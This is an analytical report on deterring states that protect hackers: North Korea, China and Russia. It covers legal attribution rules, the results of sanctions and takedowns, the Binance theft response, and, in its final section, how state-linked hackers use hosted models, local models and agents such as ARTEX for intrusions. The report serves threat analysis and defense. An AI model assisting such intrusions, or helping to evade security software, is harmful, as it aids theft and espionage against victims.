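A threat to the protecting state changes a hacker's choices only if the state passes some of the harm on to the hacker. Suppose a ransomware leader earns $2 million a year and would pay $30 million to avoid a long prison sentence. At home, a 1% yearly chance of arrest amounts to an expected cost of $300,000, so crime is still profitable. Regular foreign holidays might raise the chance to 20% and the expected cost to $6 million, so the leader would do better to stop travelling and continue the attacks.

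New sanctions on Russia barely change what a gang leader expects to gain or lose, because other Russians bear nearly all the harm while the leader keeps the ransom. The leader has more to lose if officials withdraw protection, demand a larger share or hand over the gang's money. Foreign governments can also act directly against hackers by seizing their servers or freezing their cryptocurrency, without first persuading the state to stop protecting them.

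North Korean hackers work for an intelligence service and cannot simply move to a safer business when a US court charges them, so the state's calculation matters more than their own. Employees of Chinese contractors have more choice, and their poor pay may make a legal job attractive, but a foreign charge has little immediate effect on someone who doesn't plan to travel.

Nye argues that law enforcement doesn't have to catch every criminal to be useful, because a few dramatic cases can frighten others. One example is the long sentence Ross Ulbricht received for running Silk Road, an online drug market. But Ulbricht was within reach of US police, so his sentence is a weaker deterrent to hackers whose government keeps them out of court.

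Some Americans want private companies to make hacking riskier for criminals whose governments don't act against them. According to *A Case for Cyber Privateering*, an opinion article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, President Trump has issued a national security memorandum encouraging companies to hack foreign cybercriminal groups. The article calls for going further. Such attacks could hurt a gang even if its government did nothing. But the companies would become US proxies, with the same risks of poor control and mistaken targets as other states' proxies.

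### When is a state legally responsible for hackers?

A state breaks international law only through conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. The main rules for when conduct counts as a state's own are in the articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them.

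| Situation | Relevant rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A North Korean intelligence unit robs an exchange | Article 4, on state organs | The theft is the state's act |
| A Chinese police officer tells a company to attack a website | Article 8, on instructions, direction or control | The attack is the state's act |
| A Chinese company breaks into a network unasked and later offers the data for sale | Article 8 | The break-in is probably not the state's act |
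| Russian police ignore a ransomware gang | No rule makes the gang's attacks the state's own | Russia may still be responsible for its own inaction |

Article 8 covers people who are in fact acting on a state's instructions, under its direction or under its control, and any one of these is enough. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, direction or control must extend to the specific operation, and the harmful conduct must be an integral part of that operation. Article 8 does not cover an act that escapes the state's control.

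The leading case concerned the contras, rebels whom the United States supported against Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. Nicaragua wanted the International Court of Justice to hold the United States responsible for everything they did. In 1986 the court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for all the contras' abuses. For that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place, not just that it subsidized the contras heavily and that they generally depended on it.

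A tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the 1999 case of Duško Tadić. It required "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the group's operations as well as paying for them. The International Court of Justice later declined to use that test for state responsibility in general. Even the looser test would probably not cover a gang that the police merely ignore. Chatham House thinks attacks by groups such as the ransomware gang LockBit would be unlikely to meet the requirements of Article 8.

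These tests date from conflicts in which armed groups usually needed a state to supply weapons. Hackers can buy their own tools, so a state can benefit from their work without giving them much support that a court could treat as control. Some lawyers want a lower threshold for this reason, but states that benefit from the current rules have no incentive to change them.

The rules on state responsibility also give states a reason to supervise contractors loosely. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its officials, including intelligence officers, do in an official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The state may not be responsible when a private contractor exceeds instructions, because it did not control that part of the operation. Closer supervision could prevent harmful attacks, but it would also make the state responsible for more of the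 contractor's attacks.

A state cannot always escape responsibility by blaming corrupt officials. A case from the 1920s concerned two Mexican officers who failed to extort money from a French citizen called Caire, took him to a barracks and shot him. A commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means it gave them. By the same reasoning, Russia could be responsible when an officer takes a bribe and uses official powers to protect a gang. This would not make Russia responsible for the gang's attacks, and a victim would still have to show that the officer's protection broke an international obligation.

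The most relevant obligation is due diligence, a duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used to harm other states. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow internationally wrongful cyber acts from their territory, and should seek to prevent proxies from committing them. That agreement is not legally binding, but some states and scholars argue that a binding duty already exists under the International Court of Justice's older judgment in the Corfu Channel case.

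Most states that have published their views, along with the European Union and the African Union, accept that due diligence is customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not. Two of the governments that complain most about Russian ransomware therefore reject the rule that best fits it. Chatham House notes that some states prefer unclear rules because they leave room for those states' own cyber operations.

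Supporters of the duty disagree about whether it applies only when a government knows of an attack or also when it should have known. They also disagree about whether the government must prevent attacks or only take reasonable action once one has begun. On all these views, the duty requires effort, not success, so a poor country that tries and fails does not necessarily breach it. Byman similarly distinguishes states that will not act from states that cannot.

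A state that proves another state breached international law may respond with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as freezing the other state's assets or disabling the servers behind an attack. Countermeasures must be proportionate and cannot involve force, and the victim must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. They must aim to make the other state stop or repair the damage, not to take revenge, which limits their value as a threat of punishment.

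Governments have made little use of these rules in public. When Chatham House published its study in March 2026, no state had explicitly said in a public accusation of hacking that the hacking violated international law. Fear of retribution was one reason. The UN Security Council can act without relying on these rules, but its permanent members can block it. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed a US proposal that described the Lazarus Group's hacking in detail and would have tightened sanctions on North Korea.

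Governments can expel diplomats and impose many kinds of sanctions without proving legal responsibility. So the law matters most for measures that would otherwise be illegal and for winning support from countries that take legal arguments seriously.

### The case that these states can still be deterred

In *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, Nye (2022) calls it simplistic to conclude that deterrence doesn't work in cyberspace. He argues in an earlier article that punishment is only one of four ways to dissuade an attacker, and that the other three can work when threats of punishment are weak.

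Denial lowers the benefit of an attack even if nobody knows who the attacker is. Entanglement means that an attack also hurts the attacker, for example because the two countries trade with each other. This harm requires neither attribution nor retaliation. Norms mean that an attack damages the attacker's reputation, although other countries need some idea of who is responsible.

These mechanisms can change the result in the contracted case, where the state expects a benefit of 100 and a punishment worth 40. If better security halves the benefit to 50, and damage to the state's own trade raises its expected losses to 60, the state does better to stop. This holds even though the chances of attribution and punishment have not changed. Deterrence is harder in the state-run case. Without entanglement, defenders would have to cut the expected benefit by more than nine-tenths, from 1,000 to below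 81.

Nye reaches a similar view of the real countries. He thinks entanglement can influence China but probably has little effect on North Korea, which has few economic ties. In 2009 China's military urged the government to sell some of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank warned that this would also hurt China, and the government sided with the bank. This case shows that economic ties can restrain Chinese leaders when an agency with something to lose takes part in the decision. But an officer buying stolen emails from a contractor may never consult such an agency.

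Imperfect attribution can also deter a state. A government that sees a one-in-three chance of exposure may hold back if the consequences would be severe. Nye points to China's promise in 2015, under threat of US sanctions, not to conduct or knowingly support commercial cyber theft. The promise is evidence that a threat can change what leaders say, but the word "knowingly" leaves room for contractors who steal first and look for a buyer afterwards.

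The United States has also tried to disrupt attackers continuously instead of waiting to punish them. This approach, called persistent engagement, is meant to strengthen deterrence by making attacks more difficult and expensive, as Nye explains in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*. It is promising against gangs that a state tolerates because it does not require that state's help. It has less effect on a government that can replace its losses and regards hacking as essential.

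The strongest argument that North Korea can be deterred is that a government with little trade to lose can still fear for its survival. Suppose it considers a far more destructive attack that would also bring 1,000 points of benefit. If it expects a 90% chance of attribution, a 50% chance of military retaliation once attributed, and a loss of 5,000 points from that retaliation, its expected loss is 2,250 points. It would then have good reason not to attack, even if it ignores another round of sanctions.

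History offers some support for this. Nye notes that the threat of retaliation deterred Hitler from using chemical weapons against Britain and the United States, while Japan used them against China, which could not respond in kind. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of cyber conflict, concludes that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". Successful thefts and ransomware attacks are therefore poor evidence that a protecting state would permit mass destruction. They are better evidence about crimes that do serious damage but fall well short of justifying war. For those crimes, threats of military retaliation are hard to believe, and another sanction may be too mild to deter the state.

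## What have indictments, sanctions, warnings and seizures achieved?

Since 2014 the United States and its allies have put pressure on states that protect hackers. They have warned governments, charged and sanctioned hackers, taken over gangs' servers and frozen stolen cryptocurrency. Hacking sometimes fell afterwards, but it also depends on the price of bitcoin, the course of wars and quarrels inside gangs, so a fall doesn't prove that the pressure worked.

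### The 2015 agreement with China

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, including U.S. Steel, to help Chinese competitors. China denied the accusation, and none of the officers has faced trial. In April 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions on foreign hackers and companies that profit from stolen secrets. In late August *The Washington Post* reported that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese companies, a few weeks before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit.

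China sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate before Xi arrived. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would hack companies for trade secrets to give its own businesses an advantage. The promise did not cover spying on governments. The *Post* later reported that, shortly before the visit, Chinese police had arrested several hackers at the request of the United States.

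FireEye, a US security company, published the best-known study of the results in June 2016. It had tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It saw them break into about 60 networks a month in early 2013, but fewer than ten a month by spring 2016.

Much of that decline came before the agreement, starting in mid-2014, soon after the charges against the officers and more than a year before Xi's visit. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corrupt officials, which probably made it harder for military hackers to work on the side. FireEye treated the agreement as one cause among several. Some groups may also have become better at hiding. The hacking did not stop at once. Another security company, CrowdStrike, saw attempts on seven American technology and drug companies within about three weeks of the announcement.

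The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later the United States charged two Chinese nationals with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computers, and alleged that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping its promise.

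The US threat of sanctions before Xi Jinping's 2015 state visit is still the best example of a threat changing what a protecting state did. The threat was specific, China could meet the demand without giving up its other spying, and sanctions would have spoiled a summit that Xi wanted. The resulting agreement probably reduced China's commercial hacking for two or three years, but US charges against Chinese military hackers and China's military reforms also contributed.

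### Biden's warnings to Putin

On 7 May 2021 DarkSide, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut its pipeline for five days, and many petrol stations ran dry. It paid the gang 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. A month later the FBI recovered 63.7 of them, but the price of bitcoin had fallen and they were worth only $2.3 million.

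President Biden met President Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits. On 2 July another gang, REvil, attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, as many as 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin a week later and said he expected Russia to act once the United States told it who was responsible. When a reporter asked whether the United States might attack the gangs' servers, Biden said yes.

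REvil's websites went offline on 13 July, and nobody outside has established why. Russian officials may have told the gang to stop, or the attention may have frightened its leaders. REvil came back in September, which suggests that any order from Moscow was not very firm. Reuters reported that it disappeared again in October after the United States and other countries broke into its servers.

On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced it had raided 25 addresses and detained 14 suspected members of REvil at the request of the United States. A senior US official said one of them was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. This was probably the most Russia had done to meet an American request about ransomware. But Russia had also massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine and was demanding concessions from NATO, so it had another reason to appear cooperative. It gave up little by making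 the arrests, since REvil had already collapsed.

Cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Russian prosecution of eight of the men went ahead, but it mainly concerned stolen payment card data rather than the attacks on American companies. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years. In June 2025 another court in the city sentenced the other four to five years each but released them because they had already spent long enough in custody.

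Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian REvil affiliate accused of the Kaseya attack, got a much longer sentence abroad. Polish police arrested him in October 2021, and in 2024 a US court sentenced him to 13 years and seven months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $16 million.

Biden's warnings very likely contributed to one set of arrests, but there is little evidence that they changed Russia's general policy of leaving gangs alone.

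### How many charged hackers have police caught?

| US charges | Hackers charged | Known to be in custody outside their protecting state |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military officers, 2014 | 5 | 0 |
| North Korean intelligence hackers, 2018 to 2024 | 4 | 0 |
| APT41, 2020 | 5 | 0 |
| i-Soon and APT27, 2025 | 12 | 0 when prosecutors announced the charges |
| LockBit, 2022 to 2024 | 7 | 3 |

These prominent cases are not a complete count, but they suggest that a hacker's chance of being caught depends heavily on where they live. Police caught only three of the 33 people charged, and all three were linked to LockBit. One was in Canada, one in the United States and one in Israel.

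Contract hackers can also be arrested when they travel abroad. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei at an airport in Milan. The United States accuses Xu of stealing COVID-19 research for China's Ministry of State Security while working for a Chinese company. Criminal charges can therefore limit where hackers travel and occasionally lead to an arrest.

Police have more success against the hackers' helpers in countries where they can make arrests. On 13 October 2026 the United States announced charges against 14 people over North Korean IT worker schemes that had affected more than 70 US companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026), agents made two arrests, seized about 187 devices and carried out operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. A laptop farm is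 a place where a helper keeps employers' laptops running so that workers abroad appear to be in the United States. North Korea can recruit new helpers, but each arrest makes helping look riskier.

### Have sanctions reduced the thefts?

Sanctions can affect a ransomware gang through its victims. After the US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp in December 2019, an American company that paid the gang risked a penalty. Evil Corp began using ransomware under a series of new names, which made it harder for victims to tell whom they were paying. By 2022 some of its members were using LockBit's ransomware, according to the security company Mandiant. The sanctions made the gang's business harder but did not end it, and the Russian state kept protecting its leaders.

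North Korea is a harder test, because the state itself receives the money. Fortune (2023), citing TRM Labs, reported that North Korean hackers had stolen around $200 million in 30 attacks by mid-August of that year, about 75% less than a year earlier. The United States had sanctioned several services that the hackers used to launder money, so the drop could look like a success for sanctions.

Falling cryptocurrency prices explain the decline better, because the same coins were worth fewer dollars. TRM Labs also recorded a general downturn in cryptocurrency hacking. In addition, a single theft of $625 million from the Ronin Network had raised the total for 2022. The decline was brief, and by the MSMT's count, North Korea stole about 50% more in 2024 than in 2023 and set a record in 2025.

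The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) reports TRM Labs' estimate that North Korean hackers stole $577 million in the first four months of 2026, in only two thefts. Those thefts were 3% of the attacks on cryptocurrency businesses in that period but accounted for 76% of the money lost. When so few thefts make up the total, it can fall in a given year by chance, so it is hard to attribute any single fall to sanctions.

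The US sanctions of October 2026 suggest why earlier ones had limited effect. They named Kim Ki Hyok, who leads a team of IT workers in Russia and is a senior employee of the North Korean company Alis. Greig (2026) notes in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* that the United States had already sanctioned Alis in 2024. Two Russians on the new list each allegedly laundered about $3.5 million for another North Korean company. The European Union and Australia also imposed sanctions related to North Korea that month, according to The Korea Times' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026).

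The hackers robbed Binance the day after the US announcement, but the timing proves little about deterrence because they had been preparing since June. North Korea's longer record is stronger evidence. It has been under UN sanctions since 2006, and its largest thefts have all come in the past few years. Sanctions may have kept it from earning or spending more, but they have not stopped it from stealing.

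### Russia's veto

Until 2024 a UN panel of experts investigated violations of the sanctions on North Korea. Its last annual report listed 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained.

Russia argued that the sanctions needed an end date. The United States and its allies believed that Moscow wanted to stop the panel from reporting on Russia's use of North Korean weapons in Ukraine. Whatever its motive, Russia had weakened the pressure on North Korea, another state that protects hackers.

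The sanctions remain in force, and the MSMT now does much of the panel's work, though undecided countries give its reports less weight than they gave the UN's. North Korea turned to large cryptocurrency thefts years before the veto, so the veto cannot explain them. The veto may have made existing penalties easier to evade, and it made new UN penalties look even less likely.

### The LockBit takedown

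Police can also disrupt a gang without help from the state that shelters it, as they did in Operation Endgame and in the seizure of QTFY's domains. The best-studied example is LockBit, a gang that rented out the world's most widely used ransomware in 2022 and 2023.

On 20 February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from other countries announced that they had taken control of the LockBit gang's servers. They seized its source code and obtained keys that could unlock victims' files. They also used LockBit's own website to publish information about the gang, including its affiliates' usernames. In May they named its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him.

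LockBit had a new website within a week, but its business had suffered. The National Crime Agency said in May that LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% and that its active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. Chainalysis found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

The operation probably caused most of this fall, because affiliates could no longer trust LockBit to keep their identities secret. Police also found that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete for victims who paid, which gave later victims less reason to pay. The sanctions on Khoroshev also made paying LockBit legally risky.

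Many affiliates moved to other gangs and continued their attacks, so the damage to LockBit is much larger than the benefit to the public. LockBit also survived, and released a new version of its ransomware in September 2025.

Some gangs respond to disruption by becoming more dangerous. When the FBI seized a website belonging to the ransomware gang ALPHV in December 2023, the gang told affiliates they could now attack hospitals. In February 2024 an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States. Days later US agencies reported that health care had become the gang's most common target. Change Healthcare's owner paid a ransom of about $22 million, and ALPHV's leaders apparently kept all of it and disappeared.

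The November 2026 seizure of North Korean infrastructure shows how late disruption can come. *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt North Korea’s Massive Theft of Cryptocurrency* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) describes FaceStealer, a scheme that deceived people using video calls and the names of people they knew. The scheme brought in more than $400 million over 18 months before agents seized its cloud servers. The seizure may prevent further losses, but the hackers can rent new servers for a tiny fraction of what they have stolen.

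### Fewer attacks or fewer payments?

The total that ransomware gangs collect depends on three things:

Ransom revenue = attacks × share of victims who pay × average payment

Suppose gangs carry out 1,000 attacks, half the victims pay, and the average payment is $200,000. The gangs collect $100 million. If attacks then rise to 1,500 but only a quarter of victims pay, and the average payment stays the same, revenue falls to $75 million even though the gangs have attacked 500 more organisations.

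Something like this seems to have happened. The table gives estimates from Chainalysis, which revises them as it identifies more of the gangs' addresses.

| Year | Ransom payments |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million |
| 2022 | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million |

Chainalysis reported in early 2026 that ransom payments fell by about 8% in 2025 while the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by about 50%, so gangs received roughly 39% less money per claimed victim. Victims who did pay typically paid more, with the median payment rising from about $13,000 to about $60,000.

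The 50% rise in claimed victims may overstate any rise in attacks. Gangs mainly name victims who refuse to pay, so their lists grow when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Gangs also invent victims or relist old ones. But a rise this large makes it hard to argue that attacks fell.

Direct evidence on refusals to pay comes from Coveware, a US company that handles ransomware cases for victims. The share of its clients who paid fell from about 85% in early 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Coveware's clients have hired professional help, so they may be less willing to pay than other victims, but this would not easily explain such a large fall.

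Police deserve part of the credit for the fall in ransom payments after 2023. They damaged LockBit and helped some victims recover files for free. Better backups also helped, because a company that can restore its own files has less need for the criminals' decryption key. Victims have also learned that paying does not guarantee that a gang will delete stolen data.

The earlier drop in ransom payments, in 2022, shows the risk of crediting any one policy. It followed Biden's warnings and the REvil arrests, but also the invasion of Ukraine, which split gangs with Russian and Ukrainian members and made victims more worried about sanctions. Payments more than doubled in 2023, so if Moscow had decided to restrain the gangs, it had either changed its mind or failed.

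### Freezing the Binance money

The response to the Binance theft of October 2026 was the largest attempt so far to keep stolen cryptocurrency from a state. It began with stablecoins, which, unlike bitcoin or ether, are issued by a company that can freeze the coins at a particular address. Tether froze $971.1 million of its coins 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze another $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Together they froze about 28% of the stolen money.

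The thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. No issuer can block those coins, though an exchange that receives them can. Binance later won a $6.5 billion freezing order from a court in Abu Dhabi (Varghese, *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*). Such an order can help Binance get companies to cooperate, but it cannot move coins whose keys North Koreans hold.

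Several large sums then appeared in the news, and many of them overlap.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | Tether and Circle froze stablecoins | About $1.8 billion |
| 12 November | The United States announced court permission to seize or restrain stolen coins | More than $1.2 billion |
| 23 November | The United States announced a forfeiture action | More than $1.1 billion |
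| 23 November | The United States gave a total for money frozen, seized or returned with its help | More than $2.9 billion |
| 2 December | Binance announced the first return of stolen money | About $28 million |

According to *Binance Hack Money* (Stone, 2026), the $1.2 billion was part of about $2.7 billion that was already frozen. The forfeiture action asks a court to take away the thieves' legal claim to coins that the US Department of Justice had recently restrained. So the two amounts largely cover the same money at different legal stages, and both should fall within the $2.9 billion.

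That total is about 46% of what the hackers took, which fits an official's claim that the government had halted "about half" of the theft. But Binance had received very little of it by early December. The first $28 million, less than 0.5% of the stolen money, was in USD1, a stablecoin from a company backed by President Trump's family. The coin's issuer, BitGo, could move frozen coins without the holder's consent, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026).

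Freezing the money hurts the thieves even if Binance has to wait, because North Korea cannot spend it, whoever eventually gets it back. The result is also far better than after the Bybit theft of February 2025. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* estimates that the thieves laundered at least $160 million within 48 hours. Two months after that theft, Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4% of the stolen money was frozen.

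Faster cooperation explains only part of the improvement. Bybit lost ether and similar tokens, while Binance also lost nearly $2 billion in stablecoins that their issuers could block. The next thieves could steal coins without an issuer or convert stablecoins sooner. North Korea's hackers have already adapted this way. After $75 million from the KelpDAO theft in April 2026 was frozen, they moved the rest through THORChain, a service whose operators do not refuse transfers, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*.

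Much of the remaining Binance money was still traceable in late November. According to Elliptic figures in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), $2.85 billion was frozen, another $2.35 billion was in wallets linked to the attack, and the thieves had sent $149 million in bitcoin to coinjoins, which combine several people's payments in one transaction to hide who paid whom. These sums come to about $1 billion less than the original theft. Successful laundering or changes in the coins' prices could explain the gap.

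The theft is still extremely profitable, because the unfrozen part is worth more than North Korea stole in all of 2025. The freezes may matter most later, if Chinese launderers come to expect them and start paying North Korea less for stolen coins.

### Has anyone punished North Korea for the Binance theft?

Foreign governments acted on the stolen money much faster than they acted against the state that took it. Two days after the theft, when the FBI had already blamed North Korea, President Trump said the United States did not know whether North Korea was responsible, "but if it is, we'll talk to North Korea about it". The Korea Times' *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea if it is behind* (2026) also reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Trump was open to meeting Kim Jong Un. Hopes for a summit gave Washington a reason not to impose another penalty.

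South Korea also waited. On 5 November, a unification ministry official said the government had not begun to discuss sanctions over North Korea's alleged theft from Binance and that the facts were not yet fully established, according to The Korea Herald's *No talks yet on sanctions over N. Korea's alleged Binance theft* (2026). The foreign ministry was considering its own sanctions but had not decided. Asked about new sanctions, the US State Department called on all countries to enforce existing ones, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats following Binance* (2026).

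The later US actions of 12 and 23 November targeted stolen coins and the hackers' servers. They made the theft less worthwhile but did not threaten the government with anything new. North Korea made no concessions. Kim Yo Jong accused the United States of trying to portray her country as a "cyber criminal state", and hinted at a response by saying there were "issues to reconsider in diverse aspects", according to Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026).

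This case fits the earlier argument about added penalties. Other governments did not quickly impose new penalties on the state after the largest theft on record, partly because they had few left to impose and partly because the most powerful of them wanted talks.

### Which kinds of pressure changed behaviour?

| Pressure | The state | The hackers | The profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sanctions on China, 2015 | Made a promise and probably kept much of it for a time | Broke into fewer companies, though the fall began earlier | Unclear |
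| Warnings to Russia, 2021 | Arrested members of one gang | Paused or changed names | No lasting fall |
| Criminal charges | Possibly helped to bring China to the table | Have to avoid many foreign countries | Little effect |
| Sanctions already in force | No sign that North Korea or Russia changed policy | Disguise themselves and find new helpers | Discourage some ransom payments |
| Takedowns | No visible change | Left LockBit for other gangs | Helped to reduce ransom payments |
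| Freezing stolen coins | No visible change so far | Move to services that do not block them | Kept up to 46% of the Binance money from North Korea |

In the two entries with the clearest effect on a state, the government had other interests at stake. In 2015 China wanted a successful summit and had trade to protect, and in January 2022 Russia was negotiating with the country that had asked for the arrests. Each government gave up something it could spare, and both stopped cooperating when relations worsened. Pressure of this kind seems to work best as part of a wider bargain, so it can fail for reasons unrelated to hacking.

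Takedowns and freezes are more dependable because they don't need the protecting state's consent. But they work by taking away money or tools, so they suit crimes that take time to turn a profit. Defenders can still step in after an attack if a ransomware gang has yet to collect its ransom or a thief has yet to launder stolen coins, but not if the attack itself does the damage.

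## How do these hackers already use AI?

North Korean, Chinese and Russian-speaking hackers already use AI to prepare deceptive messages, write malware, look for weak points in networks and sort through stolen data. In most known cases, they commit familiar crimes or spy in familiar ways, but faster. How they use AI now is some of the best evidence of what they would do with a stronger, unmonitored model, but that evidence covers only the hackers someone has noticed.

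Some hackers use hosted models through their own accounts or other people's. Others download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. Hackers also increasingly use agents, programs in which a model plans a task, runs other software and uses the results to decide what to do next. An agent can use a hosted or local model.

### North Korean groups

Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) came out on 29 October, the day of the Binance theft. It found that North Korean groups were using AI more, though some had gone further than others. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) describes the four stages Microsoft used to rank the most active groups.

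| Stage | Groups | Examples of likely AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalized (AI throughout the group's work) | Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet | Posing as recruiters, planting malware in private code collections, inventing job applicants |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet | Writing malware, mass-producing files for deceptive emails |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet | Possibly faking voices and video |
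| Emerging (experiments only) | None | |

Jade Sleet is another name for TraderTraitor, the group the FBI blames for the Binance theft. Between 8 and 12 June 2026 it impersonated a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions with AI, and approached people working in security, AI, blockchain and recruitment. It then did the same with two more front companies, each backed by its own web domains, social media profiles and industry knowledge. Microsoft inferred from the speed and range of this work that the group was using generative AI to study its targets and reach more of them.

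AI may therefore have helped TraderTraitor plan the theft from Binance, which also involved an invented company and fake interviews, but this is unconfirmed. The group used fake recruiters against suppliers of DMM Bitcoin and Bybit in earlier years, so the method isn't evidence that it used AI. The hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools during the break-in, but this shows only that they exploited a tool they found there.

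The evidence about Onyx Sleet, also known as Andariel, is more concrete. In August and September 2026 it created more than 100 PDF files to deceive South Korean targets. The files contained details specific to each target, and their creation times show that the group made dozens of them within minutes. Microsoft thinks an AI platform very probably produced them. The speed alone proves little, because the group could have filled in names just as fast with an ordinary template, but a template would not normally produce material tailored to each victim.

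Jasper Sleet, the operation that places North Korean workers in foreign companies under false names, uses AI to write their résumés and interview answers. It also uses AI to keep the stories of several invented employees consistent, which is tedious because one person may have to play several applicants at once.

Microsoft concluded that people still direct all these operations. According to IntelFusions, AI lets the hackers pursue the same goals much faster. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) had already found that the benefits are especially clear in operations meant to raise money, where saving effort lets the hackers approach more victims and keep going for longer.

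In March, hackers were only beginning to experiment with agents. By late October, the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet were using ARTEX, an open-source agent for penetration testing, which means authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a system. A month later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed six groups, including two backed by the Chinese state, that had misused it to speed up work they were already doing. North Korea's hackers did not need to build or steal ARTEX. They started using it when it became available, and Microsoft expects them to do the same with later tools.

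### Kimsuky's local models

Emerald Sleet, which Microsoft ranked last of the eight groups, is better known as Kimsuky. It belongs to North Korea's main foreign intelligence service and mostly spies on diplomats, academics and security researchers, but also attacks the cryptocurrency industry. The South Korean security company Genians spent months studying servers that Kimsuky used to control its malware, and in August 2026 described what the hackers had stored on them.

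The hackers had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running AI models on their own machines. The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* mistakenly calls these programs open models. Ollama works with many open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and China's Qwen and DeepSeek, so its presence does not show which model the hackers chose.

The hackers had also begun to use the software. Ollama had created the security keys it generates when first started. GPT4All had created the database it generates when a user connects a collection of documents, which the model can then search before answering a question. If the documents are stolen, this could help a spy find a few useful pages among thousands. Kimsuky had also collected software for transcribing recordings and building agents.

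Even so, Genians judged that the group was still researching and learning. Many of the stored files were introductory guides in Korean, saved from blogs and community websites. There was no sign that the hackers had trained their own model, since the large datasets and finished files that training would involve were both missing.

Running a model locally keeps the hackers' requests away from companies that might notice them. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* and The Next Web both say this is why Kimsuky does it. That is a likely motive, but the group also used commercial services. In one case a hacker wrote a question in Korean about turning off a function of Microsoft's security software, translated it into English and pasted it into ChatGPT. The group also used Cursor, a commercial AI tool for programmers.

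Another request, written with North Korean spellings, was to search some material for cryptocurrency wallet details and passwords. It ended with "Please do not do it haphazardly." Genians could not confirm that the hacker sent this request to an AI service. If it was a prompt, a spying group was using AI to look for something it could steal.

### Chinese groups and the intrusion in Taiwan

The two Chinese groups using ARTEX are Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, reports that they used it to survey networks, attack passwords and exploit weaknesses in websites. The United States has sanctioned a Chinese company over its alleged role in Salt Typhoon, so some of the users may be contractors. Hours before Microsoft's announcement, US news outlets reported that hackers had allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA and two other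 American intelligence agencies.

Other Chinese hackers use AI for a single step. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes how Earth Krahang, a group aligned with China, used generative AI to improve someone else's published demonstration of a flaw in a WordPress plugin. The new version could scan for vulnerable websites on a large scale.

Agents seem to have done much more in an attack that the Israeli security company Dream described in August 2026. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a team of agents broke into 85 accounts belonging to an Asian government and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

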